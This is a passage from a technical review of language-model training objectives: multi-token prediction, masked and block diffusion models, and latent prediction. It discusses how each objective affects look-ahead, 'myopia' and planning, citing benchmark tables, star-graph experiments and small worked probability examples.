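where H is entropy and I is mutual information. In the example this is 0.47 + 1.01 + 1.20 = 2.68 bits. Next-token prediction of X alone involves I(X; Y) only once, so they conclude that two-token prediction puts more emphasis on tokens that matter for the rest of the text. But these entropies are properties of the data, which training can't change. The equation shows where the loss places its weight, and experiments have to show whether the trained model is any different.

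In practice, programs usually avoid the independence problem through speculative decoding. The extra heads draft several tokens, the main model checks the draft in one pass, and the program keeps the tokens before the first one that fails. If the draft is A y, the main model gives y a probability of zero after A and rejects it. With exact checking, the text has the same distribution as text generated by the first head alone. Gloeckle and colleagues used this method to make a model trained to predict four tokens at once generate code three times as fast.

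The conclusion that the first head won't favour A depends on training with fixed text. It doesn't necessarily hold for methods such as Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues' *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, which turns a pretrained model into a multi-token one with an online distillation objective.

### Sequential modules in DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, brought MTP to a much larger model. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a network with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Instead of a parallel head, the network has a small extra module that predicts the token at position i + 2 from the main model's hidden state at position i and the true token at position i + 1. In the two-token language, the module's input would show whether the first token was A, so it could predict x with certainty.

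The DeepSeek module receives token i + 1 as input when it predicts token i + 2, whereas a parallel head has to predict token i + 2 without it. The extra loss therefore rewards the hidden state at position i for carrying information that will help predict token i + 2 once token i + 1 is known, rather than for anticipating token i + 1. The main model makes the same prediction one position later with all 61 of its layers, but the module has only one layer of its own. This rewards the main model for doing part of the computation a position early, which is close to a direct incentive for pre-caching. The DeepSeek report suggests that MTP may let the model "pre-plan its representations", but it presents no test of this.

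DeepSeek tested MTP on two smaller models, with 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters. It trained each with and without the extra MTP module and discarded the module before testing. The table's first row gives the next-token loss in bits per byte on a broad collection of texts, where lower is better. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Smaller model, without → with MTP | Larger model, without → with MTP |
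|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | 0.729 → 0.729 | 0.658 → 0.657 |
| HumanEval (code) | 20.7 → 26.8 | 44.5 → 53.7 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 25.4 → 31.4 | 72.3 → 74.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.0 → 53.3 | 67.5 → 66.6 |

The models became better at writing programs while their average next-token accuracy stayed the same. This is consistent with MTP making them slightly better at choice points and slightly worse at easy tokens, but the comparison does not break the loss down by token. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so 9.2 points is about 15 problems.

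### Which models train with MTP

*AngelSpec* (2026) notes that a growing number of production models use MTP, and focuses on one of them, Hy3, which has a single MTP layer. *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) lists many others, including Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's next series kept the method unchanged. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, *Mellum2 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (all 2026) give more detail.

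| Model | Extra tokens predicted | Weight of the extra loss | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0.3, then 0.1 | Mainly quality, optionally speed |
| MiniMax-M2 | 1, later 3 | 0.3, falling to 0.1 | Richer training signal and speed |
| Mellum2 | 1 | 0.1 | Quality and speed |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5 | No effect on the main model | Speed |

The weights on the extra-token losses are low. With one extra token at a weight of 0.1, the next-token loss has 91 percent of the total weight, compared with 50 percent in the star graph experiments with two heads. The puzzle results are therefore weak evidence of how strongly MTP shapes a deployed model. Research comparisons on ordinary text also often use heavier weights. *LightMTP* (2026), which predicts representations of upcoming text, sets the weight to 1 for every method it compares, including DeepSeek's.

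DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was pretrained without MTP. Its developers then froze the main model and trained a separate module that lets the system draft five tokens at once. They kept training the module as they refined the main model, but blocked its gradient from reaching that model, so the drafting does not influence how the main model computes its hidden states. A model that comes with a multi-token drafter may therefore have had ordinary next-token pretraining.

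A drafter of this kind can work because next-token models already contain information about later tokens. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025) shows that these models can predict several tokens ahead if one averages over the possible tokens in between, and that larger models do this better. The 0.55 in the two-token language is such an average and can be calculated from a next-token model's predictions after A and after B.

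### Comparing the models from the inside

If MTP makes a model look further ahead, its early hidden states should share more information with its later decisions. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin et al., 2025) compares small GPT-style models with the same architecture but different training objectives. It examines the hidden states that a model computes in every layer but the last while reading the prompt, and the last-layer state from which it later chooses each token of its answer.

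Mutual information is hard to estimate between large vectors, so the researchers first trained a compressing network, called a VQ-VAE, to replace each set of hidden states with one code from a fixed list. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurred together. If a is a code for the prompt and b a code for a later decision, the mutual information is

I = Σ p(a, b) × log( p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)) )

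It is zero if the prompt's code reveals nothing about the decision. They divided each value by the largest in the same comparison.

One dataset consisted of sentences from an artificial grammar with mostly local constraints. The information shared between the prompt states and a decision fell to about a fifth of its initial level within ten tokens. It fell slightly more slowly in the MTP model, but the researchers conclude that MTP did not substantially extend the horizon.

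In the other dataset, the models had to find a path between two nodes of a graph, which was given as a shuffled list of connections. On four-node paths, the two models had similar profiles. In both, the prompt states shared more information with the choice of the second intermediate node than with the first, as one would expect if the models worked backwards from the goal. On six-node paths, the information was spread slightly more evenly over the path in the MTP model, which found a correct path 85 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the next-token model.

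Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also tested whether a model keeps track of the correct path it doesn't take. They divided the prompt states' mutual information with that path by their mutual information with the decoy. On long paths, where the MTP model was more accurate, this ratio was 1.82 for the MTP model and 1.45 for the next-token model. On short paths, the next-token model had both the higher ratio (7.60 versus 6.29) and the higher accuracy (92 percent versus 88 percent). The ratio therefore seems to depend more on how well a model has learned the task than on its training objective.

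Ustaomeroglu and colleagues write in their introduction that MTP "modestly reduces purely myopic behavior", but in their conclusion they report no consistent differences between the two kinds of model. The conclusion fits the figures better. They also caution that they use mutual information for comparison, not as a direct measure of planning. Its absolute values depend on the number of codes and on what the compression discards. Some shared information would appear even without look-ahead, because the prompt lists the connections, which limits which nodes can come later. The researchers did not intervene on the hidden states, so their method cannot distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs either.

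### What extra heads cost

Teoh's experiments test more directly whether MTP makes next-token prediction worse. Teoh trained models from 167 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 31.5 billion tokens of educational web text, using three DeepSeek-style modules and a weight of 1. Unlike in Gloeckle and colleagues' experiments, the main network kept its full size. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the extra loss is the logarithm of the ratio between two perplexities.

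| Parameters | Next-token perplexity, ordinary training | Next-token perplexity, MTP | Extra loss with MTP (nats) | Extra loss with Soft-MTP (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 0.048 | 0.046 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 0.040 | 0.036 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 0.030 | 0.016 |

MTP made the next-token prediction worse at every size, but the loss of accuracy shrank as the models grew. Soft-MTP is Teoh's modified version, which removes part of the gradient that the extra predictions send into the network. Let p be an extra head's probability for some token, q the probability that the main model gives the same token later, when it has seen all the text before it, and y the target, which is 1 for the true token and 0 for the others. The error that drives the gradient is

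p − y = (p − q) + (q − y)

The first part of the extra head's error pulls it towards the main model's better-informed prediction. The second part is the main model's own error. Suppose the text is B w. Without B as input, the extra head gives w a probability of 0.15. With B, the main model gives it 0.25. The extra head's error on w is 0.15 − 1 = −0.85, which splits into 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.10 and 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. The second, larger part reflects only that w happened to follow B rather than x, y or z, and it averages to zero over all the texts that begin with B.

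In Teoh's models, the second part made up about 80 percent of the MTP gradient reaching the shared network, and its signal-to-noise ratio was about a quarter of the first part's. A small step along the first part lowered the next-token loss, but a step along the second part raised it. Removing the second part eliminated almost half the extra loss at 1.2 billion parameters but only about 4 percent at 167 million.

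Noise of this kind therefore can't explain most of the drop in performance in the smallest models. Competition for capacity is a more likely reason. The same hidden state has to support four predictions instead of one, and a small network has less capacity for features that help with only some of them. The drop that remained under Soft-MTP shrank by about two-thirds from the smallest model to the largest, as we would expect if limited capacity were the cause.

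The heads also share the matrix that turns hidden states into scores for each token. At the largest model size, its effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, was 496 after ordinary training, 131 after MTP and 437 after Soft-MTP. MTP may therefore harm next-token prediction through both the hidden states and this matrix.

MTP probably harms next-token prediction much less in deployed models. Teoh found that reducing the weight of the extra loss improved next-token accuracy, and DeepSeek used a lower weight, fewer modules and larger models. The loss of its 15.7-billion-parameter model changed by less than 0.001 bits per byte. If a token averages about four bytes, that is less than 0.003 nats per token, a tenth of the increase in Teoh's largest model. *Mellum2 Technical Report* describes nearly identical loss curves with and without MTP for a 14-billion-parameter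 model. Some interference still occurs in large models. When MiniMax's developers added two more MTP modules, they copied the weights of the existing one, because randomly initialised modules temporarily made the main model worse.

### Costs when adding heads later

Evidence from fine-tuning is less consistent. Cui and colleagues added heads to three pretrained models and trained the heads and models together on 10,000 examples. Averaged over eight benchmarks, MTP scored 0.4 to 1.3 points below ordinary fine-tuning. They attribute this to predictions across points where the text becomes much less predictable, such as the start of a new idea. When they left those predictions out of the loss, MTP averaged 0.3 to 0.5 points above ordinary fine-tuning. In *On the Information Loss of Multi-Token Prediction*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that MTP beat ordinary fine-tuning on average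 in all five models they tried, by 0.9 to 5.9 points. The two groups used different data, tasks and decoding rules. Benchmark scores also don't measure next-token accuracy directly.

The "information loss" that Jiang and colleagues analyse is also not a loss of next-token accuracy. They divide an answer into blocks and measure the remaining uncertainty about each true block, given the question and the model's version of that block. Then they add up these uncertainties and subtract the uncertainty about the whole answer. For a model that writes without access to the true answer, they prove that the difference equals

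Δ = Σ I(Tₘ; T₁, …, Tₘ₋₁ | X)

where Tₘ is the m-th block of the true answer and X is the question. The model's weights do not appear in this formula, so no amount of training can change Δ for a given set of blocks. With one token per block and no question, Δ in the two-token language is the familiar 0.51 bits. The formula applies equally to a next-token model, since nothing in it depends on how the model generates its text. It describes how strongly the parts of an answer depend on one another, and does not show that MTP loses information which next-token prediction would keep.

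In their experiments, relying on distant heads had a practical drawback, because the heads' accuracy fell sharply with distance. They also tried a looser form of speculative decoding that accepts a drafted token if it is among the main model's top few choices. With their variant of MTP, accepting any of the top three instead of only the first raised the speed from 1.36 to 1.53 times that of ordinary decoding, but lowered the share of programs that passed a stricter version of HumanEval from 76.6 to 74.2 percent. Under the looser rule, the extra heads influence what the model writes, and the text can drift towards continuations that are easy to draft. This bias, like that of greedy decoding, comes from the decoding rule, and the training loss does not reward it.

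### Giving up accuracy for heads that are discarded

Under ordinary next-token training, a network that gives up accuracy on one token gains it back on later ones. Under MTP, it instead gives up next-token accuracy overall, and the extra heads get better at predicting later tokens early. Teoh's perplexities are higher under MTP than under ordinary training, even though they are averaged over all positions and so already include any benefit to later next-token predictions.

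MTP therefore reduces prediction myopia in the sense that the network trades next-token accuracy for better predictions of later tokens. But discarding the extra heads removes those better predictions and leaves the main model with lower next-token accuracy, along with any useful features it learned from MTP. In Teoh's largest models, those features had mixed effects after further next-token training. The share of HumanEval problems solved within 64 attempts rose from 39.0 to 40.9 percent, while accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 24.8 to 23.2 percent.

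No published study appears to have measured the myopia gap of a model trained with MTP. *Efficient Training-Free Multi-Token Prediction via Embedding-Space Probing* (2026) relates its results to pre-caching and breadcrumbs, but it extracts multi-token predictions from frozen models and does not compare training objectives. Measuring the gap would involve blocking the gradient that passes back through attention. This would remove the signal from the losses at later positions, but an extra head at position 10 would still train that position to encode information about token 12. An experimenter could train four models, with and without MTP and with and without the block. If the block raised the next-token loss less with MTP than without it, the extra heads would be supplying some of the signal that normally comes from later positions.

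## Diffusion language models on planning tasks

A model trained with multi-token prediction still writes from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a passage of hidden or random tokens and fills it in over several steps, so it can choose the end before the beginning. This seems well suited to puzzles like the star graph, where the first choice depends on the goal, and diffusion models learn such puzzles from far fewer examples than ordinary models need. They often do worse than ordinary models when each step of an answer needs the result of the step before. Their usual training does not reward steering a text any more than next-token training does.

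### How masked diffusion works

According to *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026), a simple framework called masked diffusion underlies most open-source diffusion language models. Training takes an existing text, picks a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, and replaces each token with a mask symbol with probability t. A transformer then predicts all the hidden tokens at once. Its attention runs in both directions, so each prediction can use every visible token, whether it comes before or after. Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, write the loss as

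L = average of (1/t) × Σ −log p(xᵢ | visible tokens)

where the sum runs over the hidden positions i, and the average is over texts, masking rates and random masks.

The factor 1/t gives more weight to texts with few masked tokens. It also ensures that minimising the loss raises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data, as *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes. If the model predicts a text's tokens one at a time in a random order, each from those already visible, the negative log-probabilities add up to a total for that order. The weighted loss is the average of these totals over all orders. Because the logarithm curves downwards, this average is never smaller than the negative log-probability of generating the text in a randomly chosen order.

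The two-token language, where x always follows A but is only one of four possibilities after B, shows how this works. A masked model has to make four kinds of prediction, and the 1/t weighting gives each a weight of one half:

| Prediction | Lowest possible loss (bits) |
|---|---|
| First token, with the second hidden | 0.97 |
| Second token, with the first hidden | 1.71 |
| First token, with the second visible | 0.46 |
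| Second token, with the first visible | 1.20 |

Half the sum is 2.17 bits, the same as the lowest next-token loss. A model with exact predictions has the same total loss working from left to right (0.97 + 1.20 bits) as from right to left (1.71 + 0.46 bits).

To generate text, the model starts with a fully masked passage. At each step it predicts every masked token, and a sampling rule determines which positions to fill. In the standard procedure, filled tokens stay fixed. Some samplers choose positions at random, and others choose those where the model is most certain. *Is Your Diffusion Sampler Actually Correct?* (2026) describes how LLaDA, one of the best-known masked diffusion models, accepts its high-confidence predictions and leaves the others masked. Filling several positions per step saves time, but how many a model can reliably fill at once is an open problem, according to *Self-Orchestrating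 Language Models* (2026).

### The current models

Open diffusion models include LLaDA, Dream and Nemotron Diffusion, while Mercury 2 is available only through its developer's interface. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes an open model with 25.2 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active for each token. Google DeepMind built it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model, with less than 10 percent of Gemma 4's token budget.

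DiffusionGemma replaces tokens with random ones instead of masks, so it is not strictly a masked diffusion model. It fills in blocks of 256 tokens, usually in about 12 steps, and can revise any token until the block is finished. It then starts the next block, which makes it autoregressive from block to block. The table compares it with other models on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The speeds come from different hardware, so they are only roughly comparable.

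| Model | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 | 1,479 |
| DiffusionGemma, writing left to right | 84.2 | 79.8 | 71.4 | 204 |
| Gemma 4 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 | 303 |
| Mercury 2, high effort | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 | 600 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 | 375 |
| Nemotron Diffusion | 40.0 | 47.0 | 28.6 | 49 |

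DiffusionGemma's weights can also run in the original architecture, which writes one token at a time, and they score higher that way than by diffusion. The difference is largest on AIME, whose problems take long chains of reasoning. But DiffusionGemma's developers tuned the diffusion mode for speed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing order.

The report also gives an example where diffusion helps. Google DeepMind asked both models to calculate 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to state the answer before the working. Gemma 4 wrote −1, worked through the calculation, and gave the corrected answer, −25, at the end. DiffusionGemma also started with −1 in its draft, but changed it to −15 and then to −25 as it filled in the working further down, so later text in the block influenced earlier text.

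### Filling in a path from the goal

Trainin and colleagues compared the two approaches on star graphs. Both models used the same 12-layer transformer with about 21.5 million parameters and differed only in the direction of attention, the training loss and the sampling procedure. They counted how many training puzzles each model needed, up to a limit of 50 million, before it got more than 95 percent of test paths entirely right at ten consecutive checks.

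The number of puzzles needed to succeed rose steeply with graph size for the autoregressive models and much more slowly for the diffusion models. On some graphs, such as one with two arms of ten nodes, an autoregressive model had not succeeded with 50 million puzzles, so the experiment gives only a minimum for the gap between the two kinds of model at those sizes.

When it filled in one token per step, the diffusion model worked backwards from the goal. In the earlier example, where the path is 4 8 2 7, it can fill in 7, then 2, then 8. Each node it fills in becomes input for the next step, so each step takes at most one lookup. An autoregressive model has to do all the lookups before it writes 8.

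Masked training also trains the model on these single lookups. In half of all orders, 2 appears before 8, so half the weight on predicting 8 comes from cases where 2 is already visible. This fits Frydenlund's view that next-token models learn the task when training includes easier versions of the hard step.

The method fails when the model fills in too many tokens at once. Trainin and colleagues tested this on a graph with two arms of twenty nodes:

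| Tokens filled in per step | Average accuracy per node (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.96 |
| 2 | 99.57 |
| 4 | 75.55 |
| 8 | 35.55 |

With eight tokens per step, accuracy in the middle of the path fell to about 4 percent, because the model couldn't reliably trace several connections within one pass. It also began filling in nodes from the start of the path, usually wrongly, which suggests it had learned a little about more distant connections but not enough to use.

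The diffusion model works backwards only in some settings. In a variant with branches at both ends of the path and a given node in the middle, it worked outwards from the middle. When it had to write a ten-node path as two blocks of five, it filled in the first block from left to right, because the later nodes were not yet available, and then mostly worked backwards through the second. DiffusionGemma's blocks are much longer, but the same limit applies to any plan that extends beyond a single block.

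### When only the hard choice remains

In the most informative comparison, Trainin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to write only the node after the centre, which is the hard choice. The diffusion model could not write the later nodes first and use them to make that choice. Its advantage disappeared, and the two models needed about the same number of training puzzles. They also needed similar numbers when both wrote the path backwards, and when both received the first two nodes and only had to follow the arm.

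The diffusion model was therefore no better at working out a distant consequence in a single pass. Trainin and colleagues conclude that it found an efficient shortcut and did not learn to look ahead. Their other measurements support this. The autoregressive model's hidden states contained more information about each node's distance from the centre than the diffusion model's did. The autoregressive model's accuracy jumped twice during training. The diffusion model's jumped only once, at the same point as the autoregressive model's first jump, as if it needed to learn only single connections. Larger networks of both kinds learned from fewer puzzles, but the gap between the two kinds remained.

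For cognitive myopia, this means a diffusion model can produce a far-sighted answer with less look-ahead per step than an autoregressive model needs. Bachmann and Nagarajan showed that an autoregressive model gets the same benefit if its training data put the path in reverse. The diffusion model's advantage is that it doesn't need anyone to specify the easiest order.

### Full-size models

Earlier work suggested that diffusion suits planning. *Beyond Autoregression* describes a diffusion model that reached 91.5 percent on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and 100 percent on Sudoku. The model's training loss also prioritized difficult subgoals, so diffusion alone may not explain these scores.

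Trainin and colleagues compared two diffusion models, DiffusionGemma and Dream-7B, with Gemma 4, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, without training any of them on the tasks. The tasks were 2,976 Countdown problems, 100 Sudoku puzzles and 1,600 trip-planning problems, which ask for an itinerary that fits the available flights and the length of each stay. The diffusion models did better on Countdown and Sudoku, and DiffusionGemma was the best overall. On trip planning, Dream was competitive, but DiffusionGemma did much worse than the others. Trainin and colleagues attribute this largely to answers in a format that the scoring program could not read, so the score is weak evidence of how well DiffusionGemma can plan a trip.

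These results are much weaker evidence than the star-graph results. The models differ in size, training data and tuning, and Trainin and colleagues decline to treat the comparison as causal. The Sudoku grids must also have been small, since Dream had only 24 tokens for its answer and a full grid has 81 cells. On Google DeepMind's own Sudoku test, DiffusionGemma solved no puzzles before fine-tuning and 84.4 percent after. Diffusion may make such puzzles easier to learn, but a general-purpose diffusion model still has to be trained on them.

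### Borrowing a plan

St Sauver (2026), in *Think First, Diffuse Fast*, found that on some tasks diffusion models gain more than autoregressive models from a plan that another model wrote. This suggests that diffusion models aren't better planners in general, because better planners should have less to gain. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an autoregressive model, wrote a plan of about 100 tokens for each problem, and St Sauver added it to the prompts of two 8-billion-parameter models, the diffusion model LLaDA and the autoregressive model Llama 3.1. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

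| Test | LLaDA, without → with plan | Llama, without → with plan |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.6 → 87.2 | 82.0 → 87.7 |
| HumanEval (code) | 37.2 → 50.0 | 45.7 → 47.0 |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8 → 41.8 | 43.0 → 49.6 |
| Countdown | 19.1 → 31.2 | 19.1 → 31.2 |

Adding a plan to the prompt helped LLaDA about twice as much as Llama on GSM8K and roughly ten times as much on HumanEval. St Sauver attributes this to a coordination problem. Llama writes the first line of a solution before the second, so the second can use its result. LLaDA fills in positions throughout the answer in parallel, with only masks in the answer at the start and so no text to coordinate them. A plan in the prompt is visible to every position from the first step. Consistent with this explanation, the plan made up 24 percent of the sequence but received 43 percent of the answer positions'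 attention at the first step and about 25 percent at the last.

LLaDA also had more room to improve, which could explain part of its larger gain on GSM8K. St Sauver checked this with a compressed version of Llama that scored 73.2 percent without a plan, slightly below LLaDA. With a plan, the compressed model gained 7.1 points, compared with LLaDA's 11.6. Some of its answers became repetitive, which lowered its score with plans, so the true difference between the gains may be smaller.

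Part of the coordination problem comes from the sampler rather than from what LLaDA has learned. In the comparison of computing budgets, LLaDA normally generated 256 tokens in 128 steps, or two per step. Doubling the steps, so that it generated one token at a time, raised its GSM8K score from 75.6 to 79.3 percent without any plan, which is more than half the distance to Llama's 82.0 percent. The same change lowered its MATH500 score by 1.4 points.

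St Sauver also tested LLaDA with altered plans. A plan with the wrong strategy reduced accuracy to 59.3 percent. Plans with a strategy and no numbers reached 85.7 percent, but a plan with the right strategy and wrong numbers reached only 74.5 percent, slightly worse than no plan. Plans were therefore still useful without numbers, but wrong numbers cancelled the whole benefit of a good strategy. This doesn't quite support St Sauver's conclusion that LLaDA follows a plan's strategy but is robust to its numbers.

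LLaDA scored 74.9 percent with its own plans, which did not help it. Plans from the autoregressive Llama 3.1 were no better and reduced LLaDA's score to 74.0 percent, so this weakness is not particular to diffusion. Only plans from the much stronger Claude models helped.

The equal gains on Countdown fit the idea that sequential reasoning makes the difference. Solving a Countdown problem mostly means finding the right combination of numbers, and a plan can narrow that search for either kind of model. The result needs repeating, though, because the percentages imply that both models solved exactly 49 of the 256 problems without plans and exactly 80 with them, which is a striking coincidence. The tie without plans also differs from the results of Trainin and colleagues, who found a clear lead for diffusion on Countdown using other models and prompts. On four-by-four Sudoku, LLaDA solved at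 most 11.6 percent of grids without a plan. Any advantage diffusion has on such puzzles evidently depends heavily on the particular model.

### Plans that don't survive being put into words

Berrayana, Heakl and colleagues (2025), in *Planner and Executor*, paired autoregressive and diffusion models, with one writing a plan and the other giving the answer. The pairs usually did better when the autoregressive model planned and the diffusion model answered than with the roles reversed. On an easy set of mathematics problems, for example, the diffusion model LLaDA and a small Llama model scored 73.0 percent when Llama planned and 53.5 percent when LLaDA planned. LLaDA alone scored 80.0 percent, so pairing the models did not always help.

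Berrayana and colleagues suspected that the diffusion model's plans were poorly worded, so they trained a small network to convert that model's hidden states, instead of its written plans, into inputs for the autoregressive model. Accuracy on the hardest set of problems rose from 27.0 to 54.0 percent. The hidden states apparently held useful information that the written plans had lost, although the conversion network was trained and may have contributed to the gain.

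*Stop-Think-AutoRegress* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) builds this division into one model. The model uses diffusion to produce a numerical summary of the coming passage, then writes the passage from left to right, guided by that summary. In automated comparisons of narrative coherence and common sense, it beat models of similar size more than 70 percent of the time. Lovelace and colleagues call next-token models "inherently myopic", which is too strong given the evidence of planned rhymes. In their main illustration, a summary makes words such as "gold fish" more probable in a story about a carnival. But they computed that summary from the true continuation, so the example shows that the model can follow a plan without showing that it can make a good one.

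Together, the experiments suggest that diffusion helps when a problem has an easy place to start and the model can find it. That place is the goal in a star graph, but in a word problem it is usually the first line of working, where an autoregressive model starts anyway. Filling in later lines at the same time causes errors. A diffusion model could also solve a word problem one token at a time from left to right, but it would then lose its speed, which is the main reason to use it.

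### What the denoising loss rewards

*Adaptive Block Diffusion* (2026) writes the masked diffusion loss as a sum of KL divergences between the true probabilities of the hidden tokens and the model's. A model with unlimited capacity therefore minimises the loss by predicting the true probabilities for every mask. The visible tokens all come from the training text, so the model's guess about one hidden token is never an input when it predicts another. In the two-token language, the loss on the first token when the second is hidden is the same as in next-token training, except that it is weighted by one half, so again favouring A does not lower the loss.

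The other two kinds of myopia are harder to apply to diffusion models, which have no fixed next token. At every position, training sometimes hides the later text and sometimes shows it. The model has to predict distant hidden tokens as well as near ones, so it cannot be cognitively myopic in the sense of computing nothing beyond the next token. The star-graph results show that these predictions can still be shallow.

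Prediction myopia concerns a trade-off between predicting the present token and predicting later ones. In masked diffusion, the corresponding trade-off is between mask patterns. A passage of L tokens has 2ᴸ possible patterns, and left-to-right writing uses only L of them. A network with limited capacity may get worse at those L as it learns the others. DiffusionGemma scores lower than Gemma 4 when it writes from left to right, which is consistent with this trade-off, but other effects of retraining could also explain the lower scores.

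### Order, and filling in several tokens at once

If a diffusion model's predictions are exact and it reveals one token at a time, the order in which it fills in the tokens doesn't change the distribution of texts. In the two-token language, a sampler that draws the second token first gets x with probability 0.55. Given x, the first token is A with probability 0.40/0.55, so the sampler produces A x with probability 0.55 × 0.40/0.55 = 0.40, as in the data. If the sampler draws both tokens at once from their separate distributions, it produces impossible pairs 18 percent of the time, as independent multi-token heads do.

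DiffusionGemma's sampler is designed to limit this kind of error. It ranks positions from most to least certain and accepts tokens only while the entropies of those already accepted total no more than 0.1. The first position in the two-token language has far more entropy than that, so the sampler would accept one token, leave the other for the next step, and avoid the impossible pairs.

A subtler bias appears if the sampler chooses which position to fill based on the tokens it has drawn. Suppose it draws a candidate for each position and keeps the one the model gave the higher probability. It keeps B (0.6) whenever it draws B, but if it draws A (0.4) and x (0.55), it keeps x and draws the first token again. The probability of A x then falls from 0.40 to 0.34. This bias does not come from the training loss but from the sampling rule, which, like greedy decoding, favours tokens that are probable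 now, whatever they lead to.

Some samplers do take later steps into account. *TABES* (2026) describes one that fills in the positions expected to most reduce uncertainty about the remaining tokens. The training loss doesn't teach this. It trains a model to predict what to write at a position and leaves the order implicit, as *Where-to-Unmask* (2026) points out. If the predictions are exact and the rule chooses only the next position, without regard to the token drawn there, even a far-sighted order leaves the distribution of texts unchanged. If the predictions are imperfect, a far-sighted order can improve accuracy, as the backward order does on star graphs.

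### Sending a gradient between steps

An ordinary masked diffusion model discards its hidden states after each step and keeps only the tokens it has filled in. It therefore can't prepare a computation at one step for use at the next, and the loss wouldn't reward it for doing so. Relay, a method from Rozonover and colleagues, passes the model's final hidden states to the next step and, during training, backpropagates through them across two steps.

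The tests of Relay used difficult Sudoku puzzles and a network of about 7 million parameters, and added one component at a time. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Training method | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard masked diffusion | 20.3 |
| Masks that follow the model's own filling order | 38.7 |
| Hidden states also passed on, with a stop-gradient | 58.4 |
| Hidden states passed on, with the gradient (Relay) | 62.7 |

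The first improvement is to train on more realistic half-finished grids, because random masks produce many that would never occur when the model solves a puzzle. This change nearly doubled the model's score and requires no communication between steps.

The last two rows are the diffusion counterpart of the myopic training that Wu and colleagues used on next-token models. The version with the stop-gradient achieved 82 percent of the gain from passing hidden states on, so most of the useful information was present as breadcrumbs. Letting the gradient through added 4.3 points, or 2.6 in another version of the network, while results for individual methods varied by up to about 3 points between runs. Extending the gradient to three or four steps did not help.

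On a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model, Relay's benefit was mostly speed. It solved 42.1 percent of HumanEval problems using an average of 88 passes through the network, while a version trained without passing on hidden states solved 42.7 percent using an average of 118.

Relay rewards a model for preparing at one step for the next, which is a form of pre-caching, but it does not reward steering. During training, the tokens revealed between steps come from the correct solution, regardless of what the model predicted, and the gradient calculation treats the choice of positions as fixed. A later loss can therefore change what information the model passes forward, but it cannot teach the model to write a different digit or fill in a different cell to help later steps. Rozonover and colleagues did not measure whether the first step's predictions became less accurate as a result, so the experiment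 does not resolve the question of prediction myopia.

### Rewards for whole denoising runs

Unlike the denoising loss, which trains on fixed text, reinforcement learning pushes a diffusion model to choose early tokens for their effect on the final reward. *Mask-Aware Policy Gradients for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) treats the filling steps as a series of actions and scores the finished text. In its two-token derivation, the gradient for a token drawn at the first step depends on the final reward, averaged over everything that could happen afterwards. If that average is the same whichever token the model draws, the gradient is zero. Training therefore reinforces an early token only to the extent that it changes the average reward.

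DiffusionGemma went through a stage of this kind after its training on fixed text. The model generated its own denoising runs, and the training raised their reward while teaching it to finish in fewer steps. Its average score on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench rose by 10 points, it produced nearly 20 tokens per pass instead of 5, and its answers became about half as long. Google DeepMind attributes the extra speed to lower entropy in the model's predictions, since the sampler stops earlier when the model is more certain.

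Such training could teach a model to prefer wording that is easy to complete, just as a model scored on its own text in the two-token language could learn to open with A. Google DeepMind does not report a test for this, and the shorter answers could equally reflect more certainty about the same content. If DiffusionGemma does steer its text, the cause is probably this stage of training, not the denoising loss.

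## Predicting future representations instead of future words

Multi-token prediction and diffusion training both train a model to predict exact words, many of which no model could predict. Halfway through a recipe, a reader may know that the next step involves the oven but not whether the sentence will begin with "bake" or "place". Latent prediction instead trains a model to predict a vector that represents the later text. Ideally, the vector keeps what is predictable, such as the topic or the state of a calculation, and leaves out the choice of words. But the network being trained usually produces the vector, so it can lower its loss by changing the target, which it can't do when the target is the text itself.

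### Joint-embedding prediction and collapse

The best-known form of latent prediction is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which became established in image models. *From Alignment to Prediction* (2026) describes its three parts. A context encoder turns the visible part of an input into a vector, a target encoder turns the hidden part into another vector, and a predictor tries to compute the second from the first. Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, write the loss as a squared distance:

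L = average of ‖ g(f(context)) − f̄(target) ‖²

where f is the context encoder, f̄ the target encoder and g the predictor.

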